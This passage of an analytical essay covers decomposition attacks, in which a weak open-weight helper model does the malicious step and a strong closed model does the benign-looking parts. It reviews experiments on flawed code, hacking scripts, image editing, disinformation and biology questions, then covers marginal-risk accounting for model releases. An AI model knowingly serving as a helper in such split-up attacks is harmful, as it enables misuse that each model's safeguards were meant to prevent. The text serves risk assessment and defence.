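# Open-weight models as helpers in decomposition attacks, and what this means for releasing them

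## Why would an attacker pair a weak open-weight model with a strong closed one?

In a decomposition attack, someone splits a harmful task into parts, has AI models solve them separately, and combines the results. The best-known form uses two models. A capable commercial model with protections against misuse does the parts that are difficult but look innocent, and a less capable model that does not refuse, called the helper, does the rest. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced the threat model and its basic vocabulary. The helper is usually a model that anyone can download, so the attack bears on a long-running policy dispute over whether developers should publish such models.

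### What changes when people can download a model

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine its output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People can use a closed model only through its developer's app or programming interface. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, count a model as open if its weights are public, even if its developer keeps the training data and code private and attaches licence conditions. "Open source" is a stricter term that people use loosely. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none with the information about training data that the formal definition of open source requires. Jones and colleagues call their helpers "open-source", but the attack depends on the weights being public.

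A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given time. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest language model in the 2024 experiments, has not been one for a long time.

The most familiar safeguard against misuse is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers of closed models also filter inputs and outputs and monitor accounts for signs of abuse. These measures support one another because every request passes through servers that the developer controls. If someone gets a harmful answer despite the refusal training, a filter may still block it, or the developer may later close the account.

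Very little of this protection remains once the weights are on somebody else's computer. As Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a filter is a separate program that runs beside the model, so a user with the weights can leave it off. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, but a user can undo it by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on chosen examples. People have already produced thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them laborious.

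The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. Kapoor and colleagues note, however, that many people run open-weight models on commercial hosting platforms. Those platforms know which models they serve, and a developer could arrange some monitoring with them. This might catch careless misuse, but it wouldn't catch an attacker who runs the model on private hardware.

Developers also can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than three million downloads a month. If testers had found a comparable problem in that model, OpenAI could have stopped distributing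 it, but every existing copy would have kept working, and its owners could have shared it.

Developers can filter the training data so that a model never learns a dangerous subject, and this protection holds up better than others after the model is downloaded. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to work tolerably well for whole fields of science but poorly for simple dispositions such as the tendency to refuse. That makes it less useful against decomposition attacks, because the attacker wants a willing helper and can look for expertise elsewhere.

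### A release strategy that looks safe one model at a time

Jones and colleagues describe the strategy that developers had collectively arrived at by 2024. Companies trained their most capable models to refuse harmful requests, and released less capable open-weight models with weaker refusal training, which users could remove. The logic is that only a frontier model can carry out a complex harmful task, and it refuses, while the model that doesn't refuse is too weak to do the task. Each model therefore passes when tested separately for its ability to enable the harm, so every release looks safe.

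Many harmful tasks can be split between models. Jones and colleagues observe that these tasks often combine a part that is hard but benign with a part that is malicious but easy. The attacker can give the hard part to the strong closed model, which has no reason to refuse it, and the malicious part to a weak open-weight model that will comply and needs little skill to do it. In the researchers' image example, OpenAI's closed generator DALL-E 3 refuses to draw a nude woman walking on a beach, and the open-weight Stable Diffusion v1.5 draws her badly. The attacker therefore has DALL-E 3 draw her clothed and a version of Stable Diffusion edit the picture.

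Jones and colleagues credit the idea that harmless-looking pieces can add up to something harmful to Glukhov and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that no refusal mechanism can guarantee safety, because an attacker can complete some malicious tasks by asking a single model only benign questions. With one well-guarded model, though, the attacker can complete only tasks in which every piece looks innocent. Adding a weaker model that does not refuse makes it possible to complete tasks with an openly malicious piece, presumably a much larger class, as long as that piece is easy enough for the weaker model.

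### The threat model in notation

Formally, let *M* be the set of models the attacker can use. At each turn, the attacker chooses a model *m* from *M* and a prompt *x*, and receives an output *o* = *m*(*x*). The choice can depend on all the models, prompts and outputs from earlier turns. Let *r*(*o*) = 1 if *o* is the harmful output the attacker wanted, and *r*(*o*) = 0 otherwise. The attacker wins by getting an output with *r*(*o*) = 1 within *N* turns, and otherwise fails.

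If *M* contains a single model, or several copies of one, this is ordinary misuse testing. Adding a model to *M* helps the attacker when its strengths differ from those of the models already there. Any model in *M* can produce the winning output. In the two-model attack, every output from the closed model scores 0. The helper produces the winning output, and the closed model's contribution appears only in the transcript of earlier turns.

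As it stands, the definition counts a model as misused even when it contributed nothing. An attacker who can already write a malicious script could paste it into any chatbot and ask for a copy, and the copy would score 1. A pair of models would give this attacker no advantage over a single model, because the attacker always succeeds either way. The result is therefore meaningful only if the attacker can't produce the output alone. Uplift, the increase in an attacker's success over what they could do without a given model, depends on the same requirement, because an attacker who always succeeds alone has no room to improve.

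Jones and colleagues name two situations in which a limited attacker is realistic. One is automation, where a person sets a procedure in advance and runs it over many tasks without repairing the results. The other is a future in which models can do things that no human can, so everyone is a limited attacker. Their experiments mostly concern automation. This is a reasonable choice, but it makes the findings harder to apply to a skilled person working on one target. Such a person would probably split the task and combine the answers better than a fixed procedure does, and would also need the models less.

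### Why this is not a jailbreak

A jailbreak gets around a model's refusal training so that the model itself produces the harmful output. In a decomposition attack, the closed model answers a benign question well, which its developer never trained it to avoid. Better refusal training, the natural remedy for jailbreaks, therefore does not make this attack any harder. Jones and colleagues argue, I think correctly, that even a perfectly aligned frontier model could enable harm in this way.

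The same researchers made only light attempts to jailbreak the closed models, with limited success. They suspect that stronger jailbreaks would have worked on some of their tasks and might have beaten the two-model approach. So the experiments do not establish that pairing models was an attacker's best option in 2024. They support a narrower claim that should stay relevant for longer, which is that attackers could still misuse models by pairing them even if developers made jailbreaking difficult or impossible.

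Attackers also use open-weight models in some jailbreaks, which can be confused with using them as helpers. An attacker can study an open-weight model closely to find flaws that a similar closed model shares, a risk that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists separately. In that case the harmful output still comes from the closed model, whereas a helper does the harmful part of the work itself.

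### Open-weight, weak and unaligned

Discussions of the attack tend to treat these three properties as one, because most helpers in 2024 had all three. "Unaligned" here means only that a model does not refuse harmful requests, not that it has goals of its own.

An open-weight model can be both strong and aligned as shipped. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights shortly afterwards. At its release, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that it scored 55 on a general capability index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that it complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests. But they also found that a few lines of text could bypass its safeguards, and the safeguards of current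 open-weight models are generally easy to defeat.

An attacker can also use a closed model as the helper. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku, the least capable of three closed Anthropic models, answered some requests that the stronger two refused. The researchers therefore tried it as the helper to Claude 3 Opus. This pair did slightly better than Haiku paired with itself, but the margin was too small to be conclusive.

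The attacker needs a helper that complies and can use the closed model's answers. The attacker wants the closed model because the helper is weak, but a helper that is too weak can't use those answers. In one version of the attack, the helper thinks up harmless tasks related to the harmful one, then works from the closed model's solutions to them. When Jones and colleagues tested this version on hacking scripts, they left out the Llama 2 models because those models could not take in enough text at once to read the solutions.

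An attacker would choose an open-weight helper because it is easy to make compliant and hard for its developer to take away. If Anthropic learned that people were using Haiku as a helper, it could retrain the model, add a filter or close their accounts. The developer of an open-weight model can improve the next release, but attackers can keep using the old one.

### How far behind open-weight models are now

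How weak the helper has to be depends on the gap between open-weight and closed models, which is now a matter of months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures grow by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November.

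In cybersecurity, which several decomposition experiments study, the gap is larger. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Lee and Barry estimated that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief*, the group's newsletter, that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

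An open-weight model can lag behind closed models on average but nearly match them on a particular test. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's August 2025 assessment, gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's best closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological risk. On a task like that, an attacker with the open-weight model would have had little to gain from the closed one.

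A narrowing gap therefore gives the attacker a better helper and leaves fewer tasks that require a closed model. It also weakens the old release strategy even without decomposition, because that strategy relied on models that do not refuse being too weak to matter. Raschka points out that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would put open models further behind the frontier than the public comparison shows. The public comparison is still the relevant one for this attack, because *M* includes only models the attacker can query.

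## How much does the open-weight helper contribute in experiments?

An attacker who uses two models to produce something harmful may have needed only one. To find out, an experiment has to test each model alone. It also has to test the helper alone with the same procedure, because splitting a task into steps sometimes helps even when one model does every step. Jones and colleagues made both comparisons. They presented their paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, but the experiments date from April and May 2024.

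### The first results

Their largest experiment involved writing programs with a deliberate security flaw, of the kind someone might slip into a shared software project. Claude 3 Opus wrote 100 programming problems and three possible flaws for each, for a total of 300 cases. In the two-model attack, a frontier model wrote a sound program from a prompt that didn't mention the flaw, and the helper then edited the flaw in. The frontier model was Opus or one of the two weaker Claude 3 models, Sonnet and Haiku. The helpers were three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and two Mistral models, Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B. (The "B" stands for billions of parameters, a rough measure of a model's size.) GPT-4 graded the results and passed a program only if it worked as delivered and contained the flaw.

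The table gives each helper's success rate when it was given a single request, when it did both steps itself, and when it edited a program written by Opus.

| Helper | Alone, one request | Alone, both steps | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

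Opus alone scored 0% because it refused every time. Llama 2 70B gives the clearest result, since neither model could do the task alone but together they succeeded in more than 40% of cases. In the middle column, where Llama did both steps itself, it produced a script in 97% of cases but still almost always failed, so its difficulty was in writing a working program, which Opus could do for it.

Mistral 7B, by contrast, already succeeded about a quarter of the time without Opus, and adding Opus roughly doubled that rate. Both Mistral models did worse when they used the two-step procedure on their own, so the procedure did not help them by itself.

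In the second experiment, the attacker wanted hacking scripts for 130 tasks, which Opus had again written. Jones and colleagues had the helper work from the frontier model's solutions to related harmless tasks. Mixtral's success rate rose from 10.8% alone (14 scripts) to 21.5% with Opus (28 scripts). Mistral 7B went from three scripts to seven, which is too small a rise to rely on. Claude 3 Haiku's success rate as a helper was 13.1% with Opus and 10.8% when paired with itself, an inconclusive gain of three scripts.

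The image experiment used three sets of 100 scenes. Stable Diffusion's success rates on the three sets were 4%, 2% and 12% when it drew and edited the pictures itself, and 14%, 30% and 54% when it edited pictures drawn by DALL-E 3. DALL-E 3 alone never succeeded on more than 1% of a set. The researchers graded the images by hand, in shuffled order and without knowing which method had produced each one, so this result doesn't depend on an AI judge.

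The code results depend on GPT-4's grading. No security professional checked the tasks or the grades, and some of the researchers admit that they struggled to judge the programs without a model's help. If GPT-4 made the same mistakes in every condition, the comparisons would still hold, but the percentages themselves would be unreliable. Jones and colleagues argue that a jump from 3% to 43% is too large to be explained by grading errors. That is convincing for Llama 2 70B, but much less so for Mixtral's six-point increase on the same task.

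Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both slightly newer than the Claude 3 models, do not refuse the earlier paper's example tasks. An attacker doesn't need a helper if the strong model will do the whole task. The stronger Claude 3 models refused nearly every time, so the finding holds for them, but it might not have held a few months later.

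### How good does the helper have to be?

Jones and colleagues conclude that the danger grows with the quality of both models. The evidence is reasonably consistent for the frontier model, since Opus was the best partner for four of the five helpers on vulnerable code. It is less consistent for the helper. Llama 2 70B and the two Mistral models did much better than the two small Llamas, but the order within those groups does not match the models' quality.

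Llama 2 13B did worse than Llama 2 7B with every Claude model. The main reason seems to be refusal. All the language-model helpers were chat models used as released, with their refusal training intact. Given a program by Opus to edit, the 13B model failed to return a script in 84% of cases, and the 7B model in 45%. When the 13B model did return a script, it succeeded about a quarter of the time, slightly more often than the 7B model. With programs by Haiku and Sonnet, the 7B model had the higher success rate even among returned scripts. An attacker could have removed the refusals by fine-tuning, so the Llama figures probably understate what those models could contribute.

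Mixtral was as good as Mistral 7B at writing flawed programs alone, but 18 points behind when each worked with Opus. Refusals can't explain this gap, because neither model refused more than a handful of requests. On the hacking scripts, Mixtral was well ahead, both alone and with Opus. So a model can be stronger in general and equally good at a task alone, but still be worse at using another model's work.

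*Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) examined this ability more closely, with newer models and a more flexible attack. The helper controls the task throughout, working in a loop, and when it gets stuck it can ask a question of a frontier model that never sees the overall goal. All four helpers were open-weight models whose weights had been edited to remove refusals, so refusals were no longer an issue.

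The researchers used four settings to isolate what consultation adds:

- The frontier model gets the task directly.
- The frontier model gets the same task with an added instruction to refuse offensive security work.
- The helper works alone, with software that runs its commands and keeps its notes.
- The helper has the same software and can also consult the frontier model.

A task was a candidate if the frontier model solved it in the first setting and refused it in the second, and the helper failed it three times in the third. The score is the share of candidates that the helper then solved with consultation in up to three attempts.

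The first setting kept the developers' ordinary safeguards on. Every candidate task was therefore one that the commercial model would do when asked directly, and the refusals came from the researchers' own instruction. They describe this design as cautious because the same instruction also applied to the consultations. The setting shows that ability can leak past a strict policy, but an attacker with ordinary access to the frontier model would not have needed a helper for these tasks.

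One set of tasks came from CyBench, a collection of 43 security puzzles. GPT-5.5 solved 32 of them directly. The helper Gemma-4-31B couldn't solve 14 of those 32 alone, but it solved eight of the 14 by consulting GPT-5.5. The smaller Gemma-4-12B couldn't solve 21 alone, and solved two of them with GPT-5.5's help. These success rates (57% and 10%) aren't directly comparable because they cover different sets of tasks. However, the smaller model's 21 tasks included all 14 of the larger model's, and it solved none of those 14. Its two successes were on puzzles that the larger model could solve without help.

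Some of the recoveries may be luck, since the helper got three new attempts at tasks selected because it had failed them. Luck is unlikely to account for eight recoveries out of 14, but the smaller counts are weaker evidence.

Size only partly explains the results. Muse-Glimmer-30B, which is almost as large as Gemma-4-31B, recovered six of 21 CyBench candidates with GPT-5.5. On BountyBench, which requires exploiting a real vulnerability in a real software project, it recovered none of 22, while Gemma-4-31B recovered three of nine. A model's skill without help does not predict the outcome very well either. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B each solved 14 of the 43 BountyBench tasks alone, but Qwen recovered none of its nine candidates with GPT-5.5.

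Russinovich and colleagues compared the logs of two helpers on one BountyBench task. Gemma-4-31B sent three questions, tested each answer before moving on, and succeeded with either frontier model. Muse-Glimmer-30B failed all three of its attempts, in which it sent 18, 21 and 27 queries to Claude Opus 4.8. It kept sending questions about files that Opus couldn't open but the helper could have read itself, and it went back to questions it had already settled.

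The helper seems to need the skills of a competent agent. It has to notice what it is missing, ask for it, check the answer and remember it. In 2026 a model small enough to run on private hardware could have those skills, although most of the four models in this study had them only partly.

### How much of the gain comes from the frontier model?

Brown and colleagues define uplift with a formula. For a set of harmful tasks *T*,

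Δ(*T*) = *r*<sub>attack</sub>(*T*) − *r*<sub>weak</sub>(*T*),

where *r*<sub>attack</sub> is the share of tasks that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and *r*<sub>weak</sub> is the share that the weak model completes when asked directly. A test of uplift therefore needs tasks that are hard for the weak model and that the strong model refuses, or else the attacker could simply ask.

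To get such tasks, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing multiple-choice biology questions into harder and more harmful ones. They kept a question only if three strong models agreed on the answer, Claude Sonnet models refused to respond, and two weaker models usually got it wrong. About 1% of the candidates passed, which left 50 questions.

GPT-5 scored 1.3% when asked the questions directly, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. When the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B split the questions into pieces, sent them to GPT-5 and combined the replies, the score was between 45% and 51%, depending on how well the helper had learned to split questions. GPT-5 answered only about half of the pieces.

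The uplift is smaller than the rise from 1.3% to 51%, because 1.3% is the strong model's score alone and the formula compares the pair with the weak model. Qwen2.5-7B was close to random guessing, which is about 25% with four options. When the researchers had Qwen answer its own sub-questions as a check on the method, it scored between 28% and 33%. GPT-5's answers therefore added somewhere between 12 and 23 points, which is substantial but at most about half of the difference between the headline figures.

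The gain also depends on how often the strong model refuses direct requests. OpenAI's o3-mini answered 78% of the questions correctly when asked directly and 82% under decomposition. On a set of milder questions that the strong model did not refuse, decomposition made the results worse. The gain was also smaller on a separate set of 15 cybersecurity questions, partly because models refused fewer of them.

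One weakness of the formula is that its baseline is the weak model answering directly, so it credits the strong model with any gain from the procedure itself. This matters in Jones and colleagues' last experiment, where Mistral 7B wrote tweets to turn a particular user, played by GPT-4, against a politician. It succeeded 47% of the time from a single request, 68% when it went through all the steps alone, and 72% with Opus's help. By Brown and colleagues' formula the uplift would be 24 points, but Opus supplied only four of them. When the tweets had to work on two users at once, the rates were 18%, 25% and 34%, so Opus contributed more on this harder version. The users were simulations built on accounts from a Russian disinformation operation, so the results don't measure persuasion of real people.

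Russinovich and colleagues found something similar in biology. They gave Gemma-4-31B requests covering eight steps of a hypothetical biological attack, and an AI judge, Grok-4.3, scored the answers out of 100 against an expert's marking scheme. The model averaged 62.3 alone, 75.3 with the supporting software, and 83.1 when it could also query GPT-5.5. The software accounted for 13 of the 21 points gained. However, the software condition also gave the helper material from the marking scheme, which may explain part of that 13-point rise.

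In a further condition, Grok-4.3 was both judge and consultant, so it might have favoured its own contributions, but the average was also 83.1. The gains from consultation were largest on steps that overlap with ordinary laboratory science and small or absent on the steps closest to weaponization, where GPT-5.5's filters tended to block more of the questions. The scores measure the quality of written answers. Nobody tested whether a person could carry them out, and Russinovich and colleagues warn against treating the scores as evidence of that.

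A better partner seems to make the same helper more effective. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept one helper fixed, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model without refusals, and varied the model that answered its questions. Four AI judges compared the finished results in pairs across 600 harmful goals. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, the helper tended to produce more useful results with answers from larger models. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19% of the questions, but what it revealed was often still useful. The comparison didn't include the helper working alone, so it doesn't show how much the helper needed a partner.

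Fine-tuning on a frontier model's answers can also make the helper itself more capable. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model on harmless answers from a frontier model and closed about 40% of the measured gap between the two on harmful chemistry tasks (*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*).

All these helpers were much weaker than their partners. In an appendix, Brown and colleagues repeated their biology test with four open-weight models close to the frontier of their time. Paired with GPT-5, these models scored between 71% and 78%, far above the 45% to 51% that the small Qwen model had reached. But GPT-5 added much less to the scores of the two that rarely refused. Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% alone and 78% with GPT-5, and Qwen3-235B scored 73% either way.

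Llama 3.1-405B rose from 34% to 71%, which looks like an exception, but it started low partly because of its own refusals, which an attacker could have removed. The same applies to Kimi K2. Gemini 2.5 was a more useful partner than GPT-5 and added 12 points even to Qwen3-235B, but it also answered most of the questions when asked directly.

With 50 questions, the margins of error on these differences are around five points. The answer key was based on agreement among three models, one of which was a Qwen3 model, and this may inflate Qwen3-235B's score. Even so, with a stronger helper the attacker succeeds more often, and the frontier model accounts for less of the success.

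## How should marginal risk be counted when the harm needs two models?

Disputes about publishing model weights are usually about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and technologies make possible. Measuring it means comparing the world before and after the release. When the harm requires two models, the result depends on which came out first.

### The six steps

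The best-known method for open-weight models comes from Kapoor and colleagues, who adapted it from threat modelling in computer security. They were responding to studies which showed that an open model could help with something dangerous but not that it helped more than a web search or a closed model would. For each kind of misuse, they ask analysts to do six things:

1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and what resources that person or group has.
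2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm is possible without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical (such as spam filters) and legal.
4. Give evidence of marginal risk, by showing what open models add despite those defences.
5. Judge how easily society could defend against the added risk, possibly with the help of open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast models will improve.

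Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six may still be correct, but none is enough by itself to show that open models have made society less safe.

The researchers also tried the method on two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to search for security flaws. Attackers had long had free tools for this, defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They judged the marginal risk considerable for digitally altered sexual images of people made without their consent. Users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, non-experts could then run the fine-tuned models on an ordinary laptop, and there were already victims.

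Both judgements date from February 2024, and the one about vulnerability detection has held up less well. It depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools. By June 2026 the firm Graphistry was recommending an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, for "frontier-like" cybersecurity work, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

Kapoor and colleagues name three limits of their framework. First, it offers no way to weigh the risk of a release against its benefits or against the cost of withholding the model. The benefits they have in mind are a wider say in how models behave, more innovation, faster science, greater transparency and a less concentrated market. Second, the framework covers only harms that people already know about. Third, it can show that several organisations need to coordinate but can't make them do it. The third limit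 matters most for harm that needs two models, because the models often come from different companies.

### Applying the steps to a possible helper

When a developer is about to publish a model that could serve as a helper, an analyst identifying the threat has to name the model's likely partners and say which part of the task each model would do. If the analyst leaves out the partners, they will probably conclude that the new model is too weak to matter.

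The existing risk is harder to define. Kapoor and colleagues define it as the risk without any open models, because they were asking how much risk open models as a group have added. By that definition, nearly all the harm from pairing counts as marginal risk of open models, since a helper model that won't refuse is usually open. But when a developer is deciding whether to release one more model, many open models are already available, so the relevant existing risk is what attackers can do with the best pair available today.

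The closed model's filters and account monitoring still cover its share of the work, but the requests it receives look innocent. Kapoor and colleagues describe the same difficulty in vulnerability detection, where honest and malicious users ask a closed model for much the same thing. Later defences, such as reviewing code before installing it, therefore matter more.

To find evidence of marginal risk, the analyst would compare the best existing pair of models with the best pair that includes the new model. This takes more tests than trying the new model alone, though the analyst can skip partners that are clearly worse than others. Defence is harder because the developer can't recall the new model once its weights are released, so attackers can later pair it with closed models that don't exist yet. Nobody can test those pairs now, so they belong under uncertainties and assumptions.

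### What attackers have been doing

Real attackers do split tasks, but the evidence doesn't yet show them relying on open-weight helpers. *Keep going bro you've got this*, an August 2026 study by Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, examined prompt logs and other files that attackers had left exposed. Some attackers spread risky work over several sessions and files. The operators of one toolkit divided entire campaigns among more than a dozen AI agents, none of which was given the full objective. None of these cases shows an attacker using a model that refuses malicious requests for the hard part of a task and a willing model for the malicious part.

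One attacker came closer to using two models in that way. When a model refused to help find weaknesses in small apps that run inside Telegram, the attacker switched to an "uncensored" model, which did the work. The attacker replaced the first model instead of combining the two, and Cisco Talos does not say whether the second was open-weight.

Most of the attackers had little need for a helper. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that they used mostly closed models, which often complied once the user claimed to have permission. In the framework's terms, closed models alone posed a substantial existing risk, which left less for a helper to add. The logs aren't enough to determine how common pairing is, because they came mainly from coding tools that run on cloud-based models and probably under-represent models that people run on their own machines. For now,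 the evidence that helpers add risk comes from experiments.

### A worked example

The vulnerable-code experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which GPT-4 graded 300 cases, has enough conditions to show how the counting works. Let *v*(*S*) be the highest success rate an attacker can reach with a set of models *S*, using only the combinations that the researchers tested. Releasing a new model *m* then adds

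*v*(*S* ∪ {*m*}) − *v*(*S*).

The table is illustrative. Its figures are success rates on test cases from 2024, not probabilities of harm, and the orders of release are hypothetical.

| Already out | Newly released | Best rate before | Best rate after | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Claude 3 Opus | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Nothing | Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 3.3% | 3.3 |
| Opus | Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 42.7% | 42.7 |
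| Llama 2 70B | Opus | 3.3% | 42.7% | 39.4 |
| Opus and Mistral 7B | Llama 2 70B | 49.7% | 49.7% | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B | Opus | 24.3% | 49.7% | 25.4 |
| Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Haiku | Opus | 39.0% | 42.7% | 3.7 |

Releasing Llama 2 70B adds 42.7 percentage points to the attacker's success rate if Opus is already out, and releasing Opus adds 39.4 points if Llama is already out. These figures sum to 82.1, but the attacker's success rate with both models is only 42.7%. The sum double-counts the 39.4 points that require both models.

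Counting the releases in the order they happened removes the double counting, but it attributes almost all of the added risk to whichever developer releases second. Reversing the order would shift that risk to the other developer, even though the models and the final success rate would be the same.

Game theorists often divide a joint result with the Shapley value, which averages each participant's contribution over all the orders in which they could join. It would assign 23.0 points to Llama and 19.7 to Opus. That might be a reasonable way to share blame afterwards, but it is less useful for deciding whether to release a model. A developer making that decision knows which models are already out and needs to know what the release will change.

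### Substitutes and complements

In economists' terms, Opus and Llama 2 70B are complements, because each is more useful to the attacker when the other is available. Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B are closer to substitutes. When Opus and Mistral 7B are both available, the attacker already succeeds in 49.7% of cases, and releasing Llama 2 70B doesn't raise that rate for someone who uses only the best pair.

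An attacker who tried both pairs on every case could gain something, because Llama might succeed where Mistral failed. The gain could be from zero to 42.7 points, depending on how much the two pairs' successes overlap. But a second attempt with Mistral would probably also succeed in some cases where the first failed, so not all of the gain would be due to Llama.

Opus adds 25.4 points when both helpers are already available, even though it nearly always refused the malicious requests in the experiment. One more weak open-weight model may therefore add little risk if similar helpers are already available, while a new closed frontier model can add risk through helpers that people downloaded long ago. Jones and colleagues make this point when they write that the marginal risk of even an aligned model could be large. They advise developers to keep testing combinations of models while a model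 is in use, since any new release could create new risks.

Closed models can also substitute for one another. Claude 3 Haiku, though much weaker than Opus, reached 39.0% with Llama 2 70B as its helper, so adding Opus to that pair would raise the best rate by only 3.7 points. A new closed model adds much risk of this kind only if it can do benign work that earlier closed models did poorly. The benign work here was ordinary programming problems at the level of an advanced class, which left little room to improve on earlier models.

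Helpers aren't always interchangeable. Mixtral, for example, was a worse helper than Mistral 7B for vulnerable code but a better one for hacking scripts. A new helper adds little risk only if an existing one is about as good at the same task.

The framework of Kapoor and colleagues can handle most of this. It lets analysts measure marginal risk against baselines other than the status quo, including hypothetical ones. Their example compares publishing a model's weights with offering the same model only through an API, and they warn against assuming that the closed release is safe. An analyst could just as well use a baseline that includes particular closed models and helpers.

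Applying the steps to closed releases as well would be the bigger change. Kapoor and colleagues wrote them to assess open models, but in the example a closed release can add 25.4 points where another open release adds nothing. The closed model's developer would have to test it with other companies' helpers, which raises the coordination problem again.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had safety policies that referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Such policies could allow a company to relax its safeguards if a competitor had released a similarly capable model with weaker ones, on the reasoning that strict safeguards achieve little when attackers can use another model. But misuse risk stays the same only if attackers gain nothing from using the two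 models together. Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely, citing the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

Meta's policy at that time treated a model as critical only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If Opus and Llama 2 70B were the only models, each would meet this condition for the harm they do together. Once Mistral 7B is released, Llama would no longer meet it, even though the attacker's best success rate has risen. Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to the case of a worker who spends time in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would still hold every owner liable.

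### The dispute over baselines

The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a "high-level consensus" that people should judge the risks of openness by comparison with existing alternatives. There was less agreement about which alternatives to include. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) had noted that a baseline might include or exclude current AI systems, and might count a company's own models or only its competitors'. Counting competitors' expected future models could be worse still, because each company could then justify its own recklessness by predicting that the others would be reckless.

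*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) divides baselines for marginal risk into two kinds. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for example by assuming 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen object that if developers shift towards post-AI baselines, each new model can look safe while the total risk grows to an unacceptable level.

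The vulnerable-code figures show how this could happen. Suppose Llama 2 70B is released after Opus and brings the success rate to 42.7%. If Mistral 7B is released next, it adds only seven percentage points, but it would have added 49.7 if it had come before Llama. With a post-AI baseline, Mistral 7B's developer can honestly report a small increase, and so can the next developer. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to make open-weight releases depend on comparison with earlier ones.

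*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the objection more bluntly. It argues that if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total goes up by 10%, and that a company whose next step is too large can take smaller ones. One commenter replied, and the author agreed, that when several developers could each cause the same disaster, their risks overlap and can't simply be added up. This overlap is also why substitute helpers add so little risk, but it doesn't reduce the risk that earlier releases created.

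Going back to a pre-AI baseline would still miss the risk from paired models if each model were tested alone. Compared with a world without AI, Llama 2 70B alone adds 3.3 points and Opus alone adds none, so neither developer's assessment would include the pair's 42.7%. The choice of baseline is separate from the choice of which tools the attacker may use during the test. To catch both pairing and gradual accumulation, a developer could report how much the release improves the best available combination and how far that combination now exceeds what attackers could do without AI. This would fit Alaga and Chen's recommendations that developers state which baseline they use, be more open about risk factors, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

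### Lighter rules for weaker models

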